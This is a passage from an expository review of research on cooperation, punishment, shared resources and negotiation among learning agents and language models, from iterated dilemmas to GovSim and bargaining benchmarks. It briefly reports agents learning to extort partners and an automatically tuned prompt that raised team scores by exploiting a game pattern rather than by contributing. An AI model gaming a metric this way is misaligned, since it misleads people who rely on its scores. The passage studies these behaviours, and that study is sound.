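In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation of why two agents that try to exploit each other's learning can end up cooperating. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which each player chooses a move based on the last round. Some agents were ordinary learners, which updated their strategies often. Others were "learning-aware", meaning that they maximised their total payoff over a longer period, during which their partner updated several times.

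Against ordinary learners, the learning-aware agents developed strategies close to Press and Dyson's, even when they began by always defecting. If an agent sometimes rewards cooperation, an ordinary partner learns to cooperate more, and an agent that looks far enough ahead can detect the benefit.

Two extorters can't both get what they demand. If each insists on three times the other's gain, the only possible gain is zero, and both end up defecting for 1 point each. But unlike two unconditional defectors, they have a reason to change. In the running dilemma, an extorter loses 1 point by making an extra cooperative move, but its partner becomes 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round, which adds 1.8 points on average. Each extorter therefore learns to cooperate more, just as an ordinary learner would. In the simulations, pairs of extorters became cooperative.

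This explanation predicts that the mix of partners during training matters, and Meulemans and colleagues found that it does. Groups containing both ordinary and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other. Ordinary learners give the learning-aware agents a reason to reward cooperation, and encounters with other learning-aware agents then make them less greedy.

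Ordinary learners probably also help keep cooperation stable. An agent that faces an extorter can gain by cooperating even after a defection, but if it does this too often, its partner no longer has a reason to cooperate. Regular games against ordinary learners keep conditional cooperation profitable.

The same reasoning explains when LOLA succeeds. A LOLA agent simulates an ordinary learner that starts from its partner's current strategy. With only a few simulated steps, this learner stays close to the real partner, which is itself an extorter, so both pressures affect the agent's update. When Meulemans and colleagues had LOLA simulate 20 steps, the simulated learner moved far from the real partner, and both agents tried to extort each other and earned little. The same strategy successfully extorted a new ordinary learner, so the low payoffs didn't come from unconditional defection. Adding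 the ordinary slope against the real partner back into the update restored performance.

A later experiment tested the idea with neural networks that remembered a series of 20 games of ten rounds each. Three quarters of their opponents in training were ordinary learners. The networks learned to extort the ordinary learners and cooperate with each other, although they weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. Networks trained without ordinary learners again failed to cooperate. The result also depended on the training method. An older shaping method, M-FOS, gave too much weight to payoffs in the current game relative to later ones, and the whole group defected.

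### Adapting within a single game

These experiments divide the agents into fast ordinary learners and slow learning-aware ones, but developers can't rely on that division in practice. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents were neural networks that process the whole history of a game, which lets them adapt to other players during the game while their parameters stay fixed. Training changes the parameters more slowly, over many games. The same agent can therefore be both a fast learner that others can shape and a slow learner that shapes them.

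The agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half of them against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy's probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round were drawn at random. Weis and colleagues trained the agents with two algorithms. A2C is a standard policy gradient method that treats other agents as part of the environment. Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), as they called it, trains a network to predict the course of the game and uses the predictions to choose better actions. With both algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs with different random seeds.

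Cooperation disappeared when Weis and colleagues made either of two changes:

- They removed the fixed strategies, so that agents met only another learning agent. An agent then had no need to work out what kind of opponent it was facing, so it didn't learn to adapt during a game. Others could not gain by shaping it, and both ended up defecting.
- They kept the fixed strategies but identified each opponent at the start. For a fixed strategy, the agent received the exact probabilities, and for a learning agent it received a marker. It could now choose a good reply to each fixed strategy straight away and defect against learning agents, without having to adapt to anyone's moves.

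The second change is more informative because it left the variety of opponents intact, so variety alone isn't enough. The agents also have to infer who they are playing from the play itself, because doing so makes them respond to each other's moves.

Weis and colleagues also tested each step of the explanation separately. Agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to find a good response to an opponent within one game. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it. On a scale where mutual cooperation scores 1 and mutual defection scores 0, the extorter scored about 0.9 per round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C. When two extorters then trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation.

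That last step was less reliable with A2C, where some pairs later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The loss of conditional behaviour described above could also contribute, since these pairs no longer played against anyone else.

The result may not generalise, for two reasons. All the games had the same known length, which rules out cooperation in equilibrium. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds is long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might learn to defect near the end and unravel the cooperation. The agents also cooperated selectively. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that they recognised as not reciprocating, which protects them from defectors but also exploits unconditional cooperators.

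Still, this approach answers two of the main objections to opponent shaping, because with A2C an agent needs neither its partner's rewards nor a model of how its partner learns. It does need a suitable mix of opponents, which someone has to provide during training.

### Switching between trained policies

A designer can also build reciprocity in directly, as Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) did in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*. They wanted a version of tit-for-tat for games such as the Coin Game, where cooperating is a whole pattern of behaviour and no single action can be copied. Their agent works as follows:

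1. Before the game, it trains a cooperative policy that maximises the sum of both players' rewards, and a selfish policy that maximises only its own.
2. During the game, it starts with the cooperative policy. After each of its partner's moves, it estimates how much the partner gained by departing from that policy, and keeps a running total.
3. If the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough to cost the partner several times what it gained. It then resets the total and cooperates again.

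In Coin Games of 1,000 rounds, two tit-for-tat agents earned 63 points each, compared with 69 each for two unconditional cooperators and 2 each for two selfish agents. A selfish agent earned 108 points against an unconditional cooperator, which lost 56, but only 33 against a tit-for-tat agent, which lost 14.

A loss of 14 points over 1,000 rounds is small, but nothing makes it shrink in longer games. The agent forgives after every punishment, so a partner that never changes can exploit it repeatedly. M-Qubed avoids this by setting a fixed limit on its total loss. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a version that never forgives once the total passes the threshold. It lost only 1 point to a selfish partner, but earned just 48 with a copy of itself, because estimation errors sometimes triggered permanent punishment.

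This agent doesn't need to know how its partner learns, but it needs the partner's rewards, both to train the cooperative policy and to estimate what the partner gains by deviating. Foerster and colleagues object that methods like this one and M-Qubed are less general because they write reciprocity into the program instead of letting it emerge. But a designer can see in advance what will trigger a punishment and how long it will last, whereas the cooperation in Weis and colleagues' experiments depends on how training goes.

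### Learning whom to punish

In many games, withdrawing cooperation hurts everyone, including those who did nothing wrong. If players can fine each other, they can aim the punishment at the defector. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) developed agents that learn which actions to fine. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another player's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. It treats those actions as defections and imposes larger fines for more harmful ones. It doesn't need to know the other player's rewards.

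Punishing also lowers the punisher's own payoff, so the agent fines less often when fines don't reduce defections. It divides the game into periods and checks whether defections fell in each one. If they fell in only two of ten periods, for example, it punishes 20% of later defections.

Tang and colleagues analysed a game in which five players each decide whether to put 1 unit into a common pot. The game triples the pot and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 0.6 of its own unit and loses 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a non-contributor δ, contributing is more profitable when δ is above 0.1, because the fines then total more than 0.4. In simulations, the agents needed larger fines. They all cooperated when δ was at least 0.3, even if imposing a fine cost the punisher up to 1.4. When δ was 0.2, they cooperated fully only if this cost was at most 0.4.

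Cooperation is less surprising here than in the other experiments, because the fines change the game. Tang and colleagues set the fines to cancel the gain from defecting. In the Coin Game, taking the other player's coin earns 1 point and the full fine is 1.1, so stealing is a net loss if the victim always punishes it. The agents also punish by a built-in rule rather than deciding whether punishing is worth it. A self-interested designer might prefer an agent that leaves the punishing to others.

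Fines can also push a player below what it could guarantee itself in the original game. Without fines, a player that contributes nothing to the common pot gets at least 0. With the fine of 0.7 in Tang and colleagues' main experiment, it could lose up to 2.8 points per round if all four other players punished it.

In the Coin Game, these agents avoided each other's coins almost completely, while LOLA learners that had a separate punishing action did so only partly. Without the network that identifies defections, the agents' combined reward fell from 24.6 to almost zero. Adjusting how often to punish made practically no difference in any of the four larger games, probably because copies of the same agent soon respond to fines. The adjustment matters more against a partner that doesn't respond. It saves the punisher money, but also lets a sufficiently persistent defector escape most of its fines.

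## Do learning agents share a common resource without exhausting it?

Agents that each learn to maximise their own reward usually exhaust a shared resource, and they often end up with no more than their security level. They do better if they can keep others away from the resource, or if their training makes them learn as a group. Language models that only follow instructions sometimes preserve the resource and sometimes exhaust it, depending on the model and whether the agents can talk to each other.

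### Contributing to a group goal

The simplest group dilemma has no stock to exhaust. In the contribution game of Stimpson and Goodrich, described earlier, each agent divides its units between itself and the group, and *k* sets how much a kept unit is worth. With two agents, one unit each and *k* = 0.6, the payoffs are:

| | Other contributes | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 1, 1 | −0.25, 1.25 |
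| **Keep** | 1.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 |

Contributing lowers an agent's payoff by 0.25 whatever the other agent does. An agent that keeps its unit never gets less than 0, so the security level is 0.

Crandall and Goodrich report that Q-learners cooperated in this game in about 40% of cases with two agents, 35% with three and 20% with ten. They drew *k* at random in the runs they plot, so these figures cover very different games. With two agents and *k* = 0.51, contributing lowers an agent's payoff by only 0.02, but with *k* = 0.9 it lowers it by 4, while full cooperation is worth 1 in both cases. Letting the Q-learners remember the last round made little difference. The plotted runs lasted 10,000 rounds, far fewer than learners with memory needed in the two-player dilemma.

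WoLF-PHC and the no-regret learner Exp3 settled on contributing nothing in almost all settings, with two players and with ten. M-Qubed, which observes the other players' actions, cooperated.

Stimpson and Goodrich also studied agents that predict the others' moves from past play and favour the actions that should pay best. Predictions don't help here, because contributing a unit lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount whatever the others do. The agents therefore choose at random, with a bias towards small contributions that grows as they respond more strongly to expected payoffs. With five agents, three units each and *k* = 0.6, the average payoff is 0.5 if they ignore expected payoffs and 0.012 if they respond strongly.

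#### Why larger groups do worse

Aspiration learners contribute less in larger groups, as described earlier, partly because there are more combinations to try. The way they respond to each other also lowers contributions. Suppose ten agents have one unit each and *k* is still 0.6. If *c* of them contribute, an agent that keeps its unit gets 0.25*c* and a contributor gets 0.25*c* − 1.5. A lone contributor now gets −1.25, and contributors get more than the security level only if there are at least seven of them.

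If all ten have an aspiration of 1, a contributor is satisfied only when everyone contributes, but an agent that keeps its unit is satisfied as soon as four others contribute. After a typical random round with five contributors, the five who kept their units do so again, while the contributors choose at random and about half of them stop contributing. Contributions therefore dwindle until fewer than four agents contribute. Only then do all ten choose at random again, which gives them another chance of finding an outcome that satisfies everyone:

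| Aspiration of all ten agents | Contributors needed to satisfy everyone | Chance when all ten choose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | At least 9 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | At least 8 | 5.5% |
| 0.25 | At least 7 | 17% |

A large group is therefore likely to settle on an outcome in which some agents contribute nothing.

#### Language models and private costs

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether language models accept a private cost to benefit their team. An agent could answer a question for its own reward, or give up that reward and pay a cost to discover a hidden danger in its partner's task. Malenfant scripted the partner and varied the cost and the agent's share of the team reward. The second choice always benefited the team, but it benefited the agent only if its share exceeded 0.35 plus the cost.

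Three models that received only instructions switched close to this boundary. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when its share was just below it and always paid when its share was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 also switched near the boundary, but still paid in 46% of all cases in which paying hurt it. Fable 5 paid in 98% of those cases. All three models understood the payoffs perfectly, so they differed in how they acted on them.

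Malenfant then improved the models' prompts automatically. For Muse Spark 1.1, the team's success rate rose from 22% to 100%, while the share of agents that paid for information fell from 51% to almost zero. The new prompt relied on a pattern in the game: the option that looked best was always the dangerous one. When Malenfant changed the pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one version and zero in another. A higher team reward is therefore poor evidence that agents have learned to contribute.

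### When the resource can run out

Each round of the contribution game starts afresh, but a fishery's stock carries over from one round to the next, so overfishing now reduces what everyone can catch later.

Suppose two fishers share a lake that holds at most 40 tons of fish. Each month, both choose at the same time how much to catch. If together they ask for more than is in the lake, each ton goes to a randomly chosen fisher who still wants more. If fewer than 4 tons are left, the fish die out. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to 40 tons.

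A fisher that asks for the whole lake gets at least half of it on average. It can't guarantee itself more, because the other fisher can also ask for the whole lake and leave nothing for later. Counted as the total catch over the rest of the game, its security level is therefore half the current stock. The table shows how this level depends on the first month's catches:

| Catches in the first month | Tons left | Stock next month | Each fisher's security level next month |
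|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 15 and 10 | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| 20 and 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 20 and 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Two fishers who each take 10 tons a month can continue forever, and each catches 120 tons a year. If both ask for everything in the first month, they get 20 tons each and nothing afterwards.

Overfishing also hurts the fisher that holds back. If one takes 20 tons and the other takes 10, and both then stop for a month, the lake recovers fully. Over the two months, the first fisher catches 20 tons, as much as it would have by sharing fairly, but the second catches only 10.

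A guarantee based on the long-run average is useless in this game. Either fisher can destroy the lake in the first month, so neither can guarantee itself an average monthly catch above zero over an endless game. Every learner meets that standard, however badly it does, so the total catch is more informative.

An agent has less incentive to leave fish in the lake when the group is larger. A ton left in a lake below capacity doubles by the next month, but if the *N* agents divide that month's fish equally, the agent that left it gets back only 2/*N* tons. That is one ton with two agents, 0.4 tons with five and 0.01 tons with 200. The agent can still benefit from leaving fish if this sustains the stock for many months, but that depends on how much the others catch.

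### Agents trained on a shared stock

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment with deep reinforcement learning in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Twelve deep Q-learners moved around a grid collecting apples. Apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby, but never grew back in an area that the agents had picked clean. An agent could also hit another with a beam that removed it from the game for 25 steps. Each game lasted about 1,000 steps, after which the apples were restored.

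An agent playing alone learned to harvest sustainably. The group went through three phases:

1. For about 900 games, the agents were poor at finding apples, so the stock stayed healthy and they collected a lot.
2. They then became so good at collecting that they exhausted the apples in every game. At the worst point, they collected less than half as much as when they had moved at random.
3. After about 1,500 games, they began to remove each other with the beam. With fewer agents collecting at any moment, the apples had time to grow back, and the total harvest slightly exceeded its original level.

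The recovery came from conflict rather than from agents learning to take less for the others' sake. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. When only one of the twelve agents had the beam, it drove the others out of a territory, harvested there sustainably and collected more than they did. Inequality was also higher on maps that made it easier to keep others out. An agent that excludes others has a reason to conserve its area, but the others lose access to it.

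*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, November 2026) reports results for a simpler fishery. The lake holds 20 tons per agent, and the stock doubles each month up to that limit. Each agent sees the stock and asks for one of eight catches, from 0 to 50 tons. After a million training steps, the agents played for 12 months, starting with a full lake. Each agent could sustain a catch of at most 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over the 12 months.

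| Learning rule | 5 agents: months fished | 5 agents: catch each | 200 agents: months fished | 200 agents: catch each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Q-learning on the team's average reward, little exploration | 12 | 113 | 1 | 20 |
| Kant-Q, separate exploration | 5.4 | 50 | 1 | 20 |
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 12 | 120 | 12 | 120 |

The ordinary Q-learners emptied the lake in the first month. They averaged 20 tons each, which is their security level, since an agent that asks for as much as the others gets at least an equal share of the lake. Their exploration probably contributed to this, because five agents choosing at random ask for about 106 tons on average, more than a full lake holds, so an agent that holds back early in training rarely benefits.

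Rewarding each agent with the team's average catch helped five agents but not 200. It also left the catch unequally divided, because this reward depends only on the total. When each of the five agents explored in half of its training steps instead of a tenth, the team learned to catch almost nothing. Each agent had probably learned to catch little to offset the others' large random catches, which stopped once training ended.

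A Kant-Q learner estimates what each catch would be worth if every agent chose it. It updates an estimate only in rounds when it receives a signal that everyone made the same choice. It soon learns a low value for everyone taking 50 tons and a high value for everyone taking 10. Bharadwaj and colleagues proved that all the agents' estimates converge to the same values if the agents keep updating every estimate.

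This method has the same difficulty as a group of aspiration learners, because the agents must all make the right choice at the same time. If five agents explore independently in half of their steps, the chance that they all explore and pick a given catch in the same step is (0.5/8)⁵, or about one in a million. Shared exploration avoids this by giving all the agents the same random sequence, so they try the same catch every month. The time they need then barely depends on group size.

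However, Kant-Q does not protect learners against agents that don't use it. If one agent always takes more than the rest, the agents' choices never match, and the learners learn nothing about that agent. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest adding a test for such agents and a safer fallback strategy. Without these additions, the method is much better suited to copies of one agent under a single developer's control than to a resource that anyone can use.

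### Language models with instructions but no training

Researchers have also had language models manage a shared resource without training them on the task. The models receive the rules and a record of earlier months, so they can adapt during a game, but their parameters stay fixed.

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced the best-known test, GovSim, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The stock doubles each month up to that limit and collapses if it falls below 5 tons. The models choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean water. A group survives if the resource lasts 12 months.

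Each of the main models played 15 games. GPT-4o survived in 53% of them, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other models never survived. Several exhausted the resource in the first month of every game, with an average catch of 20 units per agent. This average equals the security level, as it did for the Q-learners, but in groups of Llama-3-8B the catch was so unequal that some agents must have received much less.

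These models are now old, but the experiments still help explain the failures. When asked to choose a catch on their own, the models chose a sustainable one at most 30% of the time. Survival increased by four months on average when the researchers added one sentence about what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Kant-Q's learning rule uses the same reasoning, but here the researchers supplied the sustainable limit. Preventing the better models from talking increased overuse by 22%.

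Their cooperation was also vulnerable to a selfish newcomer. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents establish a norm for three months, then added one told to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch from 66 to 35. In some games, though, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

#### Newer versions of GovSim

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write binding laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The laws could limit catches, move fish between agents or expel a member. Each agent needed seven fish per round and starved, leaving the game for good, if its catch and savings fell short. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five games per model in each condition. The table shows how often groups completed all 12 rounds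 without anyone starving.

| Fish supply | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful throughout | 52.5% | 75% |
| Falls until it only just covers everyone's needs on average | 5% | 5% |
| Falls until it can't feed everyone | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement with plentiful fish is only suggestive, because it is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Under the worst scarcity, two changes each raised the survival rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. One gave the group a reserve of 100 fish, and ten of its eleven successful groups kept all five members. The other let the models reason for longer, and every successful group reduced its membership. Outcomes for individual agents therefore differed greatly despite the equal rates, because a group can count as surviving after expelling some of its members.

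Agents can also improve their coordination without talking. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked each agent to work out a division of the task from what all of them could see and from its publicly assigned role. Agents using this method earned a total of 400 in GovSim, compared with 207 for agents that tried to predict each other. Copies of one model tend to predict the same thing and react in the same way, so prediction gives them no agreed way to divide the resource. When they start from a shared view of the situation, this similarity helps them coordinate. The method should help less when agents reason differently, although repeated interaction gives them a chance to adjust to each other.

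In all these versions, the agents have equal rights to the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a version in which one agent may take everything left in the pool. Even if the others hold back, the resource then lasts only if that agent does too.

### Letting a planner divide the resource

Another approach is to train a planner that decides how much each player receives from a common pool. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) did this for human players in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*. Each person chose whether to return some of the proceeds to the pool or keep them. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate human players, then used this simulated population to study different ways of dividing the pool. With real people, the trained planner produced a larger surplus than simpler rules did. Its allocations were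 more generous when the pool was fuller, and it temporarily gave less to people who had kept everything.

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) studied a planner for networks in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*. Each simulated player shares a pool with its neighbours and either contributes to it or keeps what it has. Contributions grow, and the planner divides the result. Players tend to copy others who earn more. The table includes the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one player has everything.

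| How the pool is divided | Final share of contributors | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | Almost 0 | Not comparable, as resources run out |
| In proportion to contributions | About 0.5 | About 0.65 |
| By the trained planner | Almost 1 | About 0.3 |

Equal division fails because players who contribute nothing to a pool get the same share as those who contribute. Proportional division removes this advantage but creates a poverty trap, because a player with too few resources to contribute receives nothing and can't recover. The planner's approach depended on how many neighbours a player had. It protected players with few neighbours from poverty, rewarded those with a moderate number for contributing, and limited how much accumulated around the best-connected ones. Oin and colleagues turned this into a simple formula that worked almost as well as the planner.

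In both studies, the planner changes what players get for contributing, so the results don't show that the players would cooperate without the planner. The planner also needs control over the resource, and the agents in GovSim don't have to give up that control.

An agent without such control can still try to influence the others through its own contributions. Kulkarni and Brunswicker (2024) tested this in *Learning Nudges for Conditional Cooperation*, with three aspiration learners and one agent trained to increase their contributions. In each of 25 rounds, every player had one token to keep or share. The game multiplied the shared tokens by 1.6 and divided them equally among the four players. Total contributions were 8–9% higher than in a group of four aspiration learners. The trained agent lost 0.6 tokens for each one it contributed, but its training reward was based on the others' contributions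 and did not include this loss. An agent trained on its own payoff would contribute only if the others contributed enough in response to make up for the loss.

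## Do learning agents reach good agreements in negotiation?

Reinforcement learning usually teaches language models to claim as much as they can in a negotiation. If both sides do this in the games researchers have studied, each gets exactly its security level. Opponent shaping leads most agents to a better division. Models trained only to follow instructions nearly always reach an agreement, but weaker ones sometimes accept deals that are worse than walking away.

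### What a negotiator can guarantee itself

In most negotiations, either side can refuse to agree. Suppose an item costs a seller $30 and a buyer would pay up to $50 for it. Any price in between benefits both. Each side can guarantee itself a gain of 0 by refusing every offer, but it can't guarantee more, because the other side can refuse too. The security level is therefore 0 for both. The Nash bargaining solution is a price of $40, which gives each side a gain of $10. A price of $25 would leave the seller $5 below its security level.

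If a negotiator has another option, such as a second buyer, its security level is the value of that option. Negotiation researchers call this its BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *PieArena* (2026), a test of negotiating language models, defines it as the walk-away payoff, below which a rational negotiator should not accept a deal.

In some games, the agents can't walk away. A fixed rule always divides the goods, whatever they claim, so an agent's security level is the share it gets by claiming everything.

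### An early item-splitting game

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, trained small neural networks to divide at most five peppers, five cherries and five strawberries between them. Each agent had a private value for each type of item. The agents took turns, and either could accept the other's latest proposal. If they hadn't agreed within a randomly chosen limit of four to ten turns, both got nothing.

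The random limit mattered because, with a fixed limit of ten turns, the first agent could wait until its last turn and then make a very lopsided offer. The second agent had to accept it or get nothing, so the first could push the second agent's payoff almost down to its security level.

Selfish agents learned to divide the items fairly when they could see each other's proposals. Each gave up items it valued less, and so got more than half of what the whole pool was worth to it. When proposals were hidden and the agents could only exchange strings of meaningless symbols, they didn't learn to negotiate. One agent took everything, and which one did was more or less random. Together they earned 75% of the highest possible total, slightly less than the 77% that selfish agents earned without any communication.

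Prosocial agents, which each received the sum of both rewards, earned 99% of the maximum using the symbols alone. They earned 95% without communicating at all, so the symbols added only four percentage points.

Cao and colleagues suspected that selfish agents failed to use the symbols partly because each game was independent of the others. An agent that lied in one game faced no punishment in the next. Later experiments repeated the game with the same partner, which made reciprocity possible.

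### When a rule always divides the items

Duque and colleagues changed the item-splitting game so that every round produces a division. Both agents state their claims at the same time, knowing each other's values. If there are *q* units of an item and the agents claim *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them, the first agent receives

*q* × *p*₁ / max(*q*, *p*₁ + *p*₂)

If the claims add up to no more than *q*, each agent gets what it asked for. Otherwise the agents share the units in proportion to their claims.

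Take a simplified case with one unit of each of two items. The first item is worth 10 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, and the second is worth 1 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2. An agent can claim only the item it prefers or claim everything:

| | Other claims its preferred item | Other claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim preferred item** | 10, 10 | 5, 10.5 |
| **Claim everything** | 10.5, 5 | 5.5, 5.5 |

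This is a prisoner's dilemma. Claiming everything gains an agent 0.5 whatever the other does, and costs the other agent 5.

The rule also determines the security level. An agent that claims everything gets at least half of each item whatever the other agent claims, which guarantees it 5 + 0.5 = 5.5. It can't guarantee more, because no claim gets it more than half of any item if the other agent claims everything. So if both agents claim everything, each gets exactly its security level. This is calculated from the rule, and neither Duque and colleagues nor later users of the game report it.

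Cooperation should be easy to sustain here if the game repeats without a known end. If agents respond to greed by being greedy forever, an agent gains nothing by being greedy first as long as the next round counts for at least a tenth as much as the current one. In the running dilemma, the next round must count for at least a third as much.

### Training language models to divide items

Piche and colleagues trained language models in three games of ten rounds each:

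- A prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. The models saw the actions only as "A" and "B", so they couldn't simply recall what they had read about the game.
- Split No-Comm, which uses Duque and colleagues' rule to divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each type is worth 1 or 10 per unit, and the agents can't exchange messages.
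- Trust-and-Split, in which the agents divide ten coins. Each agent privately receives a different hand from rock, paper and scissors. Coins are worth 10 each to the agent with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The agents exchange messages before they make their claims.

They first used ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent maximising its own reward, to train small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model initially earned more than mutual defection pays, then lost this advantage during training. In the splitting games, the Qwen models also did better than greedy play for a while, but the Llama and Gemma models started badly and moved directly to greedy play.

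The policy gradient argument predicts the same outcome for learners that ignore history. These models had access to earlier rounds and could have learned to reciprocate, so memory alone didn't prevent this outcome.

Piche and colleagues then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, the shaping method that rewards an agent for helping its partner when recent play has gone well. The table shows average payoffs per round. The first two rows are calculated from the rules of the games.

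| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security level | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Full cooperation | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |
| Ordinary training, with a copy | 1 | About 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment, with a copy | About 3 | 109.8 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, with a greedy agent | Just under 1 | 82.0 | 26.2 |
| Unconditional cooperator, with a greedy agent | 0 | 68.3 | 17.5 |

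Pairs of Advantage Alignment agents earned well above their security level in every game. A greedy partner could push an Advantage Alignment agent only slightly below that level, but it pushed unconditional cooperators far below theirs. Advantage Alignment agents also somewhat exploited unconditional cooperators. In Split No-Comm they earned 134 to the cooperator's 103, though the cooperator still earned more than it would have in a pair of greedy agents.

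A harder test of a trained agent is whether a new agent can learn to exploit it. Piche and colleagues froze their Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a new agent against them. The new agent learned to cooperate because that earned it the most. This is good evidence that Advantage Alignment agents are robust to exploitation, but unlike M-Qubed, they have no proven limit on their losses.

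Piche and colleagues tested whether a simple instruction could achieve the same result by telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explaining what cooperating and defecting meant in each game. The instruction worked fairly well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in either splitting game.

#### How reliable is the method?

In both splitting games, two of the eight training runs produced greedy agents. Few agents in Trust-and-Split therefore earned close to the average of 41.6. If the two greedy runs earned 27.5 each, the other six averaged about 46 out of a possible 50.

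The method also depends on the opponents agents face in training. In half of the games, the agent played an older version of itself. Without these older versions, the agents in Split No-Comm became greedy and earned 82.7. But varied opponents alone are not enough, as Weis and colleagues also found. When Piche and colleagues kept the older versions but removed the term that Advantage Alignment adds, agents became greedy in all three games.

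If the weight on that term is too small, the agents behave like ordinary learners. If it is too large, they can increase the term by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative advantages is positive. Piche and colleagues also tried the Qwen settings on a model from another family, Olmo 3, and all three runs broke down into malformed output. They didn't adjust the settings for Olmo, so poor tuning may explain the failures, but so far the positive results come from one family of small models.

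### Training one side to bargain over a price

Other researchers train a single negotiator against a partner that doesn't learn. This tests how well an agent can gain at its partner's expense, but gives little evidence of how two learners would negotiate with each other.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer on real products. Its reward was its share of the surplus, the difference between the buyer's budget and the seller's cost. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software stopped it from selling below cost.

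The buyer first learned to open with offers so low that, for a while, many negotiations ended without a deal. It then raised its opening offers and made more deals. Later it lowered them again, but by then it was better at keeping the seller talking, and it still closed about 90% of possible deals.

On new products, training raised the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals from 24% to 84%. In the example with a cost of $30 and a budget of $50, an 84% share means a price of about $33 instead of the fair $40. The seller stays above its security level but earns only about $3.

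Such gains can come with fewer agreements. Against GPT-5.4, a stronger seller that it hadn't been trained against, the trained buyer earned more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 did in the buyer's role. But it reached a deal in only 75% of cases where one was possible, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4. Both sides lost whatever they would have gained from the missed deals.

Bargaining for oneself doesn't always reduce the total surplus. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) describes a seller that learned to seek out buyers with larger budgets. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), one seller offers several products to several buyers. Training on the seller's own surplus also improved the match between buyers and products, and a seller with 30 billion parameters equalled or beat models with more than a trillion. A selfish seller has a reason to find the right buyer when the total surplus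 depends on who buys what, but with one buyer and one item, a better price for one side is a worse price for the other.

### Deals that are worse than walking away

A negotiator that never accepts a loss-making deal is secure in this setting. One that occasionally accepts such deals can still profit overall, but each is an avoidable mistake, and a partner that can provoke them repeatedly can push the negotiator's average profit below zero.

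#### Trained negotiators

Whether training prevents these mistakes depends partly on how they affect the reward. Liu and colleagues penalised their buyer for going over budget, and the share of negotiations in which it did so fell from 10.35% to 0.10%.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, used a reward without such a penalty:

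| Outcome | Reward for Liu and colleagues' buyer | Bargaining reward in Bergemann and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable deal | Share of surplus | Share of surplus |
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Deal worse than walking away | Negative, as low as −1 | 0 |

With the second reward, an agent that closes a deal might gain something and can't lose anything, so it has a reason to close deals even when it should walk away.

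Bergemann and colleagues first trained two Qwen models to imitate negotiations between copies of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and then trained them by reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent, GPT-4.1. To test whether the models would walk away, the researchers included cases in which the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's limit, so any deal would leave at least one side worse off.

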